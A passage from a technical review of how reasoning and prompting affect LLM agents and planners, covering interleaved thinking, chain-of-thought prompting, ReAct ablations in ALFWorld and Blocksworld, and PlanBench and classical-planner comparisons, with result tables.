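where *r* is reasoning, *a* an action and *o* an observation. This is the same order as in ReAct with a thought before every action. Each new piece of reasoning can draw on everything before it, including the earlier reasoning. The report contrasts this with two alternatives:

| Arrangement | When the model reasons | What its context holds when it chooses the third action |
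|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only at the start | Before the first action | The initial reasoning and two actions with their results |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | Before every action | Two actions with their results, and new reasoning |
| Interleaved thinking | Before every action | Two pieces of earlier reasoning, two actions with their results, and new reasoning |

In the Colorado orogeny example, an agent that reasoned only at the start could not have thought about the ambiguous name "High Plains" when it came up. An agent whose harness discarded earlier reasoning could have dealt with the name, but it would have lost its first thought, which set out the order of the searches, from its context. It would then have had to work out again what the searches were for.

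MiniMax tested the effect of discarding earlier reasoning by removing it before each call to the model. The technical report gives the result only in words, as a consistent gain from keeping the reasoning. MiniMax (2025) had published figures for the original M2 in a post titled *Interleaved Thinking Unlocks Reliable MiniMax-M2 Agentic Capability*:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Gain in points |
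|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software issues | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-Bench | Conversations in which the user can also act | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Difficult web research | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | Research and reasoning | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Tasks modelled on professional work | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

According to the technical report, the improvement was particularly large in deep search and software engineering. The BrowseComp figures support this for search, but the gain on software issues is the smallest in the table. This may be because a coding agent can recover much of its progress by reading the files it has changed, whereas a customer-service agent's reasons for asking a question may exist only in its earlier thoughts.

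The model could reason before each action in both conditions, so the test measures the value of keeping earlier reasoning, not the value of new reasoning between actions. M2 was also trained on trajectories that included earlier reasoning, so some of the loss may come from giving it contexts unlike those in its training. A model trained without retained reasoning might lose less.

MiniMax published the figures because many users' harnesses were discarding the reasoning by accident. A widely used OpenAI interface had no way to send the reasoning back to the model, and many applications failed to send it back even through interfaces that allowed it. A few lines of code could therefore make two agents with the same model and prompt perform very differently.

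Deliberate policies on what to keep in context also vary. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, written for its models with downloadable weights, tells developers to keep the reasoning during a series of tool calls and drop it after the final answer. In MiniMax's own BrowseComp tests of the later M2.7, the harness cleared all the model's replies and tool results once they filled 30% of the maximum context. With M2's context of 192,000 tokens, that threshold would be about 58,000 tokens.

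### What "think step by step" still adds

In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly improved a GPT-3 model's results on maths problems. Many newer models write out steps without this instruction. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the example of Mathstral, a mathematics model that was given only a problem statement and wrote a complete step-by-step solution with the right answer. The paper raises the possibility that explicit instructions to reason now interfere with such models.

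How much the sentence adds depends on the comparison. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 open-weight models in three conditions, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off:

- With chain of thought, the prompt included "Let's think step by step."
- For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer alone, without any working.
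- For a forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens.

Responses often contained reasoning even when the prompt asked for only an answer. On GSM8K, 43% of these responses ran past 16 tokens, and a separate model that read a sample of these long responses found a reasoning step in 63%. All responses were long when the prompt gave no instruction about showing working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances".

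The strongest model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers also ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The gap arose mostly because 79% of its requested answers were long. If *w* is the share of long answers, *C* the accuracy with chain of thought and *F* the accuracy of forced answers, then the gain over requested answers should be roughly

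(1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*) = 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points,

which is close to the measured 2.7. The formula assumes that long answers do as well as chains of thought and short ones as badly as forced answers. It worked less well on some other tests, and failed on HotpotQA, where a long answer is often just a long name.

The 2.7-point figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to add the sentence to a prompt. The 16.0-point figure is closer to what written reasoning contributes, although cutting a model off can also disrupt its answer in other ways. A small gain from the sentence therefore doesn't show that reasoning has stopped helping.

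Ariel and colleagues' table of published findings includes two other recent studies with similar results for models with built-in reasoning. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting had a negligible benefit for dedicated reasoning models and a larger one for models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones. In a 2026 study by Preet and colleagues, prompting techniques brought small gains, while switching on built-in reasoning added between 2.1 and 12.7 points, depending on the model.

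An instruction that doesn't improve the answer can still slow a model down by making its output longer. In one example from Ariel and colleagues, a model without a reasoning mode switched on used 12 tokens for a forced answer, 84 for a requested one and 218 with "Let's think step by step." The requested answer was already correct, as was the chain of thought, so the instruction added 134 tokens without improving accuracy. Ariel and colleagues don't report average running times.

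Exemplars without worked steps helped GPT-3 a little in 2022, but they can now lower accuracy by suppressing the reasoning that models learned in training. When Ariel and colleagues put five such exemplars before a request for the final answer, average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.7 points. The models had imitated the short answers, and the share of long answers dropped from 43.7% to 4.0%. When the models were forced to answer without reasoning, the same exemplars raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

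OpenAI's advice to developers reflects these changes. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users of its o-series, an earlier line of reasoning models, to avoid the phrase "think step by step" and to keep instructions brief and clear. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide recommends reasoning models for complex tasks and multi-step planning, and notes that its other models benefit from more explicit instructions on how to do a task. A prompt for a reasoning model therefore mainly has to describe the task, the tools and any constraints.

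### Planning habits that the prompt doesn't show

MiniMax moved some planning instructions from the prompt into the model's weights. Its engineers wrote detailed prompts for building applications, with instructions to write a specification before the code, keep a to-do list for complex tasks and test the work. The model produced trajectories with these prompts in its context. MiniMax then removed parts of the prompts before training on those trajectories, a technique it calls prompt distillation. The model learned to produce the same behaviour without all of the instructions.

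Someone who asks such a model for an application may therefore get a specification, a to-do list and a round of tests without requesting them. The speed reward could also lead the model to call tools in parallel without being told to. MiniMax doesn't report how reliably M2 keeps these habits once the instructions are removed, so someone reading the prompt would have to run the model to find out.

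Training also makes experiments on prompts harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues could create an action-only agent by deleting the thoughts from its exemplars, because PaLM wrote thoughts in that format only when the exemplars contained them. When a prompt tells a current model to reason, deleting that instruction may change nothing. This could mean that the instruction never helped, or that training had already built in the behaviour it was meant to produce.

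The plan itself can be misleading too. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on artificial maths problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities the solution needs. Earlier researchers had found that models trained this way calculate only those quantities, and took this as evidence of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained models on correct solutions with unnecessary steps, the models wrote unnecessary steps too. When the researchers asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the solutions still included calculations from the original question. A short, tidy plan may therefore follow a pattern copied from the training data rather than be worked out from the question.

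## Which parts of a ReAct prompt do the work

The models of 2023 and early 2024 copied their exemplars closely and wrote thoughts only if the exemplars contained them. This makes the effect of each part of a prompt easier to test on them than on models that reason without being asked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested such models by altering one feature of ReAct's ALFWorld exemplars at a time. An extended version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an action-only prompt, more models and the WebShop store.

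As in the original ReAct tests, each prompt normally held two exemplars of the same type as the agent's current game. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60, ten of each type, to save money.

### Changing the thoughts

In one of the exemplars, the agent has to find an apple and put it on a side table. It eventually finds the apple in a garbage can. These are the alterations to its thoughts:

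| Version | What the exemplar contains | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Thoughts at important points | "Next, I need to put it in/on sidetable 1." |
| Thoughts at the start | One long thought before the first action | "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it." |
| The same, without names | General words in place of objects and locations | "The object is more likely to appear in one of the different locations." |
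| Placebo | Thoughts with no information about the task | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." |
| Reversed order | The sentences of each thought in reverse | "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple (3)." |
| Failures | Two impossible commands, with the reply "Nothing happens" | `put apple 3 in/on sidetable`, before the agent has picked it up |
| Failures with explanations | The same, with a thought after each failure | "Nothing happens because I do not have apple 3." |

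The table below gives the share of games each model won. The two GPT-4 columns are for its March and June 2023 versions.

| Version | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (March) | GPT-4 (June) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3% | 44% | not tested | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 50% |
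| The same, without names | 41% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 26.6% | 46.6% |
| Placebo | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Reversed order | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Failures | 43.3% | 47% | 50% | 60% | 53.3% |
| Failures with explanations | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 30% |

(The 2024 version of the study gives GPT-3.5-Instruct 44.7% with ReAct instead of 50.7%.)

Moving the thoughts to the start helped every OpenAI model. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 27.6% to 46.6% and the March GPT-4 from 23.3% to 43.3%, while Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 50%. Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's success doesn't come from alternating thoughts with actions. However, ALFWorld is well suited to planning at the start, because objects stay where they are unless the agent moves them. A general plan to find the apple, take it and put it down is still right 20 steps later. The Colorado orogeny question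 was different, because a search turned up an ambiguous name partway through.

They also conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little, since placebo thoughts did no worse than real ones on three of the five models. The action-only results suggest a different explanation. The June GPT-4 won 70.0% of its games without thoughts and 26.7% with them, so the thoughts greatly reduced its success rate. One run printed in the study suggests how. The agent had found a pencil and had to put it on a shelf. It wrote that shelf 1 was empty, "so I need to find another shelf", then rejected shelf 2 because there was a mug on it, and never completed the task. It succeeded at the same task when the thoughts came at the start.

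The "failures" results should also be compared with the ordinary action-only prompt, because their exemplars contain no thoughts, only actions with two mistakes added. Compared with that prompt, they raised three models' scores by 3 to 10 points and lowered the June GPT-4's by 10. Most of GPT-4's apparent gain from seeing failures therefore probably came from removing the thoughts.

### How certain the differences are

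For a success rate *p* measured on *n* games, the usual 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.5, this is 12.7 percentage points for 60 games and 8.5 for 134. (The intervals in the published version are about 9.8 points either way near 50% for every model, which is the margin for 100 games.) The margin for a difference between two rates is larger still. These are the approximate 95% intervals for four of the changes, treating the two sets of games as independent samples:

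| Change from ReAct | Measured difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, thoughts at the start | +19 points | +8 to +30 |
| GPT-4 (March), thoughts at the start | +20 points | +4 to +36 |
| Claude 3 Opus, thoughts at the start | −7 points | −24 to +11 |
| Claude 3 Opus, placebo | −27 points | −44 to −10 |

The gains for the OpenAI models look real, though GPT-4's could be small. Claude's drop from moving its thoughts could easily be chance. Its drop from the placebo is too large to dismiss as chance, which suggests that the content of the thoughts mattered for Claude. Claude also scored 13 points below its action-only score with the placebo, though that gap is within the margin of error.

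The altered prompts used fixed exemplars for each type of game, so these intervals don't cover the uncertainty that comes from the choice of exemplars. In the original experiments, PaLM's success rate varied by 23 percentage points depending on which exemplars the prompt contained and in what order.

### Changing the exemplars

Verma and colleagues also altered the tasks in the exemplars and how the agent solved them:

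- **Synonyms.** In the exemplars, "cabinet" becomes "cupboard" and "microwave" becomes "oven". The game itself keeps the old names.
- **Different instance.** The object goes to a different location, and the agent searches some places twice.
- **Shortest solution.** The agent walks straight to the apple, with `go to garbagecan 1` as its first action.
- **All types.** The prompt has six exemplars, one for each type of game, with the matching one last.
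- **One other type.** One of the two exemplars comes from another type, such as an exemplar about cooling for a game about cleaning.
- **Both other types.** Both exemplars come from another type.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (March) | GPT-4 (June) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 50% |
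| Different instance | 30% | 42.5% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 46.6% |
| Shortest solution | 20.1% | 39.5% | 50% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| All types | 32% | too long | 23.3% | 23.3% | 50% |
| One other type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 20% | 60% |
| Both other types | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

When both exemplars came from another task type, every model's score fell to between 0% and 6.6%. This is the main evidence for the study's central claim that ReAct works because the exemplars closely resemble the task. On this view, the model adapts a similar solution from its prompt rather than reasoning about the task. The task types share most of their actions, so an agent that reasoned should have coped with the change.

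Much of the collapse has a simpler explanation. The prompt doesn't list the game's commands, so the agent can learn their exact wording only from the exemplars. When a heating game came with exemplars about putting objects down, nothing in the prompt showed how to phrase the command to heat something. Most of the other pairings had a similar gap. An agent could have known that it should heat a potato and still failed to write a command the game accepted.

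The other rows fit this explanation. One matching exemplar was usually enough, whether it came with one mismatched exemplar or five. GPT-3.5-Instruct was the only model that did clearly worse when one exemplar came from another type.

Two smaller experiments better support the claim about similarity, because their exemplars showed every command the agent needed. When GPT-3.5-Instruct had to put two objects somewhere after seeing exemplars that placed only one, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When it had to put an object somewhere after seeing exemplars about heating, which also involve picking things up and putting them down, the rate fell from 18% to 0%. The model apparently couldn't repeat a routine it had seen or leave out part of one. Both results come from a single model.

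The synonym test is less reliable because of what looks like a find-and-replace error. In one printed exemplar, "open refrigerator 1" has become "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", and a potato has become a "saucepanato". GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% may therefore reflect a garbled command as much as a sensitivity to synonyms. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, give better evidence that names matter. They replaced names consistently throughout planning tasks without changing the rules, and could cut the performance of recent reasoning models by over 70%. Their names came from a model trained to choose misleading ones, so the drop is close to a worst case.

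### Thoughts followed by impossible actions

If thoughts guide actions, the action after a thought should usually be valid. Verma and colleagues found that this action was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku. They take this as a sign that the models can't act on their thoughts.

These rates don't separate bad decisions from bad formatting. Haiku never wrote commands in the right format in any game, so most of its 90% may have nothing to do with its thoughts. The study also doesn't report how often an action was invalid when it followed another action instead of a thought, which would show whether thoughts made invalid actions more likely.

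Formatting had a large effect. The Claude models won no games until the prompt told them to write one action at a time and start with the action. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%. GPT-4o won no games with any version of the prompt because it kept explaining why earlier actions had failed instead of writing a command. Two papers from 2026, however, report a 48% success rate for the same model on ALFWorld. A score of zero in this study is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to plan.

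The WebShop results are hard to interpret for a related reason. No model exceeded 9% with any prompt, compared with 40% for PaLM in the original paper. GPT-4 scored 4% with ReAct and 8% with the action-only prompt, a difference of two purchases out of 50. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen shopping requests had less in common with the exemplar, but they didn't test this.

### The same question in Blocksworld

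*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) examined how the similarity between the examples in a chain-of-thought prompt and the problem being solved affects performance in Blocksworld, where a validator can check every plan. It used 261 problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. These are easier than the three-block problem because no block is ever in the way, so the model only has to stack the blocks in the given order from the bottom up.

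They compared prompts that ranged from very general to very specific:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21% | 10.3% |
| Exemplars from Blocksworld in general, with plans only | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| The same, with the state before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| The same, with a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
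| Exemplars of building one tower, with plans only | 8.8% | 18% | 15.7% |
| The same, with the reasoning | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The general method is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. It always works and takes at most twice as many actions as necessary.

In Stechly and colleagues' table, the general method did nearly as well as the most specific prompt on GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, and better on Claude. This doesn't quite support their claim that only the most specific prompt gave a large improvement. Whether the exemplars showed a simple procedure mattered at least as much as how specific they were. Writing out the state before and after each action hardly helped GPT-4 and made Claude worse, so the exemplars evidently didn't get these models to use the extra steps well.

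The evidence on problem size is stronger. The exemplars had towers of two or three blocks, while the test problems had up to 20. With every prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the towers grew, even though the procedure for building them stayed the same. Self-consistency made the results worse.

The same thing happened when GPT-4-Turbo joined the last letters of words or simplified long arithmetic expressions. To see whether small errors were adding up, Stechly and colleagues tested five models on all 118 single-digit calculations that the expressions could contain, and every model got them all right. The researchers conclude that the models hadn't learned the procedure from the examples in the prompt. But simplifying a long expression also requires finding the right bracket and copying everything else correctly, which the test didn't cover.

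The exception was a coin-flip task, where GPT-4-Turbo with exemplars tracked the coin perfectly through four flips and stayed above 90% until 31 flips. Exemplars with wrong reasoning worked almost as well as correct ones on this task, scoring 96.8% against 98.9%. This fits a result in *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022), where replacing the numbers in maths exemplars with Greek letters made little difference.

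### Tests on newer models

All the models in the ALFWorld study are now old. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, ran similar controls in ALFWorld with newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B. In place of ordinary ReAct thoughts, their agent proposes up to four actions, writes a note about each, and then rates each action with its note in view.

When they replaced the notes with generic text of the same length, the accuracy of single decisions changed by about 1 point at most. When they swapped the notes between actions, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points. The models were therefore using the content of the notes. The effect over 134 complete games was larger for Qwen:

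| Notes | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 81.3% |
| The purpose of each action | 86.6% |
| What the agent last saw at the place in question | 87.3% |
| A prediction of what would happen | 90.3% |
| Predictions swapped between actions | 76.1% |

The predictions helped even though two thirds of the objects they placed at new locations weren't there. Chen and Chen argue that a note mainly gathers what the model already knows about an action, so the model doesn't have to search a long context for it. If ReAct's thoughts work the same way, that is a reason to place them close to the actions, contrary to what the OpenAI models' results suggested in 2024. Gemma-4-31B also gained from predictions, but only from 70.9% to 76.9%, and each condition was run only once.

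Other recent experiments also found that content matters. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave a model 400 choices between two ALFWorld actions, each with a plausible but wrong reason for picking the worse one. The original model followed that reason 81.75% of the time. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing the space for thoughts from an agent that solves visual puzzles lowered its score from 57.5% to 51.75%. A single chain of thought scored 30%, so most of the agent's advantage over it came from other parts, such as dividing up the work and running code to check answers.

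But an agent may not need a thought before every action. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, deleted all the thoughts after a certain step and had the model choose the later actions again. It often chose the same actions, sometimes several steps later. The earlier actions and their results stayed in the context and may also have helped. After training to skip unnecessary thoughts, the model wrote 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens on four benchmarks, with results comparable to those of ordinary training.

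Exemplars can still matter. In *DETOUR* (2026), a benchmark in which one agent searches by questioning another, changing the single exemplar could alter accuracy significantly. *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems* (2025) compared prompts for an agent that asks people about their homes. Adding an example to an action-only prompt improved accuracy, and adding thoughts as well usually improved it slightly further.

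But the exemplars don't always have to match the task closely. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), recordings of earlier runs helped a GPT-4o agent even on harder tasks with apps it hadn't seen. Randomly chosen recordings worked better than a fixed set of simplified, handwritten examples. Where similarity does help, a program can find suitable exemplars. The agent in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) retrieves past runs with goals like the current one, so the developer doesn't have to write new exemplars for every type of task.

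### Agents without exemplars

Many current agents get only instructions and a list of tools. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) includes a ReAct prompt of this kind for ALFWorld. The prompt tells the model to think, choose an action and observe the result, and lists every available action at each turn.

The finding about mismatched exemplars doesn't apply directly to such an agent, because it has no exemplar to copy and doesn't have to guess how to phrase a command. The list of actions is valuable in itself. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025), including it changed success rates in ALFWorld and a similar science game by roughly 10% to 20%. Leaving out exemplars can also improve results. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that sample ReAct loops worsened the output of an assistant for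 analysing faulty computer chips, and that clear instructions were more stable.

Similarity may still matter for a zero-shot agent, because it relies on what it learned in training and may do better on tasks that resemble its training examples. A developer can't tell from the prompt how close that resemblance is, but can test for this weakness as Stechly and colleagues did, by making tasks longer or renaming their parts while keeping the rules the same.

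Format matters with or without exemplars, since a harness can reject a sensible action because of how the model wrote it. The action-only comparison is also still useful, as the June GPT-4's 70% shows, but it is harder to run now because the models in *Thinking Inertia* (2026) kept reasoning even when told not to. A test on a current agent therefore has to check the output for reasoning before counting a run as action-only.

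## How well prompted planners do when every action is checked

A success rate is weak evidence of planning because it counts the runs that end in the right state and leaves out how they got there. In ALFWorld, an impossible command only returns "Nothing happens", so an agent can try dozens of them and still succeed. Failures are just as hard to interpret. The agent may have violated one precondition in an otherwise good plan or never come close to the goal, or the goal may have been impossible from the start.

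*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with video generators, which are not language-model agents but can also "solve" a puzzle by drawing its solution. Up to 35.2% of the videos for a puzzle ended with a frame showing a solved state, but none of the 1,890 videos passed when a program checked whether each sampled frame was legal and followed from the one before.

### Hidden rules and a validator

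To check actions in the same way, researchers need exact rules for the task. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote theirs in PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems that lists each action's preconditions and effects. The language model gets only a description in ordinary English, and the validator checks its actions against the PDDL.

In one of their tasks, two servers each handle one batch of traffic, and a third batch is waiting. The goal is to have all three batches on the first server and the second server switched off. This plan is valid:

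1. Remove the second server's batch.
2. Assign that batch to the first server.
3. Assign the waiting batch to the first server.
4. Switch off the second server.

If an agent starts by switching off the second server, the validator reports a broken precondition, because a server can be switched off only when its load is zero, and this server's load is 1.

### Fifty tasks, nine methods

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used this set-up to compare most of the methods from earlier sections. They wrote ten tasks in each of five domains: Blocksworld, a robot with two grippers, parcel delivery, server traffic and hospital beds. Forty of the 50 tasks were solvable, and their shortest plans ranged from 2 to 63 actions. They made the other ten unsolvable with small changes, such as removing the only truck in the destination city.

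Four models attempted each of 50 tasks once with each of nine methods (six offline prompting strategies and three online agent designs), for a total of 1,800 runs. The online agents had tools for reading the task, inspecting the current state and acting. An impossible action ended the run.

The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved, and the average number of tokens per run over all 50 tasks. Step-Back prompting has the model list the task's constraints before it plans.

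| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 57.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 1,500 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 77.5% | 27.5% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 4,300 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 75.0% | 17.5% | 65.0% | 22.5% | 2,900 |
| Step-Back | 57.5% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 3,000 |
| Self-Refine | 57.5% | 7.5% | 50.0% | 22.5% | 7,100 |
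| Tree of Thoughts | 42.5% | 17.5% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 32,300 |
| ReAct (online) | 40.0% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 25,600 |
| Reflexion (online) | 35.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 28,700 |
| ReAct with a critic (online) | 35.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 45,100 |

Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and did worse with three of the four models. Success depended more on the model than on the strategy. The models' average success rates across the offline strategies ranged from 17% to 61%, while the strategies' average success rates across the models ranged from 28% to 48%.

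Most failures came from impossible actions, which appeared in 89% of the failed offline plans. Depending on the strategy, 46% to 64% of the offline plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, while 2.5% to 9% used only possible actions but missed the goal. Of the successful plans, 83% were as short as possible.

The gains from prompting are less certain than they appear in the table. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it had failed with direct prompting, and failed one that it had solved. If the prompt made no difference, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. But the study made 20 such comparisons offline, which makes it more likely that at least one would look impressive by chance. To correct for this, the strongest result needs a probability below 0.05/20, or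 0.25%. None of the gains passed. Ten tasks gained and none lost would have narrowly passed, with a probability of 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

Chain of thought raised the scores of three of the four models by 15 to 20 points, so it probably helps, but forty tasks are too few to tell by how much.

### Why acting should not have been harder

Every model did worse online than offline, even though an online agent can do as well by planning first and acting afterwards, as the proof by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues shows. Four calls to the environment were enough to get everything in the offline description. The simulator starts in the same state as the validator and follows the same rules, so a plan that is valid offline also works online. A four-action plan would take nine calls, with four to get the description, four to act and one to report that the agent has finished. The limit was never below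 20 calls. For longer tasks, it was three times the length of the shortest plan, and every successful offline plan in the study would have fitted within the limit.

The environment therefore can't explain why GPT-4o fell from 57.5% with direct prompting to 40% with ReAct. The cause must be how the agent's design presents the task to the model, what the agent looks up, or when it commits to an action, but the proof doesn't establish which. Presentation may matter, since the wording differed between the two settings. In the server task, the offline description names the server that should end up with all the traffic, while the online one specifies only that the traffic should be on one server "if possible". The goal is the same because the other server has to be off, but the online agent has to work that out.

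The agents rarely checked the state before acting, even though they were told to check when unsure. Only 7.3% of their actions followed a check made since the previous action, and in 58% of the runs in which an agent acted at all, it never checked. This explains why the agents benefited so little from being online, but not why they did worse than offline planners, which can't check the state at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan, but they didn't test this by making an agent write out its full plan first.

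Adding a critic barely changed how often impossible actions ended runs on solvable tasks (66% with the critic, 67% without it). The critic was the same model reading the same history, and it couldn't inspect the state. Its rejections also used up calls, so 15% of runs with the critic hit the call limit, compared with 0.6% for plain ReAct.

The strict rule of ending a run at the first impossible action suits a hospital or a data centre, where a bad action can do lasting harm. But it removes one of ReAct's main advantages, the agent's ability to read an error message and try something else. In ALFWorld or on a command line, many failed actions only use up a step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that online agents would do better if the environment reported violations without ending the run.

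They also deliberately chose older models, because the methods in the table were designed for models that don't reason at length by themselves. A reasoning model already does part of what these methods add. The results are therefore a fair test of the prompting methods but a poor guide to how well current models plan.

### Impossible tasks

A planner should also recognise when no plan exists. The prompts explained how to declare a task unsolvable, but the models did so in only 32 of the 360 runs on unsolvable tasks (8.9%). Thirteen of the 22 correct offline answers were for one task, in which the robot had no free gripper and so could never pick up a ball. No model correctly declared more than four of the ten tasks unsolvable with any one method.

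In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, the models wrongly declared a task unsolvable only once. They seem to have assumed that every task had a solution. Of the online runs in which the agent failed to recognize that the goal was impossible, about nine in ten ended with an impossible action, which counted as damage under the rules of the test.

A model that is good at finding plans may still fail to recognise when no plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was nearly perfect on solvable Blocksworld problems but recognised only 27% of unsolvable ones.

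### From PlanBench to reasoning models

That near-perfect score came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems introduced by Valmeekam and colleagues that became the standard test of whether language models can plan. In their 2023 experiments, the best model, GPT-4, produced valid plans for only about 12% of problems across several domains. Results were even worse when the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with unrelated or meaningless ones, a change that does not alter the problem for a classical planner.

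Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning*, list the results of models from 2024 on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems:

| Model | Valid plans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 54.8% |
| o1-mini | 340 | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 62.7% |
| o1-preview | 587 | 97.8% |

Of o1-preview's 13 failed plans, 12 contained an impossible action and one missed the goal. The smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, wrote plans with impossible actions 39.5% of the time, so training a model to reason wasn't enough by itself to prevent them. o1-preview was also expensive, at $42 per 100 problems, and took about 40 seconds per problem.

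Newer models do well on harder parts of PlanBench too. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested four sets of problems, including delivery tasks and versions with disguised names. Without an outside planner, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97%. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and its scores varied widely between sets.

PlanBench is no longer hard for the best models. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 actions or fewer.

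### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a recent planning competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each prompt contained the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt at writing a complete plan without tools, and VAL checked the result.

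The study compared the models with classical planners, which had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. Most earlier studies used the planner LAMA as their baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, another planner, won its category in the 2023 planning competition. Each domain has 45 tasks. The Gemini 3.1 Pro results come from a 2026 revision of the study.

| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
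|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 28 | 34 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 41 | 44 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 20 | 36 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 31 | 45 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 20 | 30 |
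| Total | 204 | 234 | 205 | 161 | 245 |
| Total with random names | 204 | 234 | 152 | 142 | 231 |

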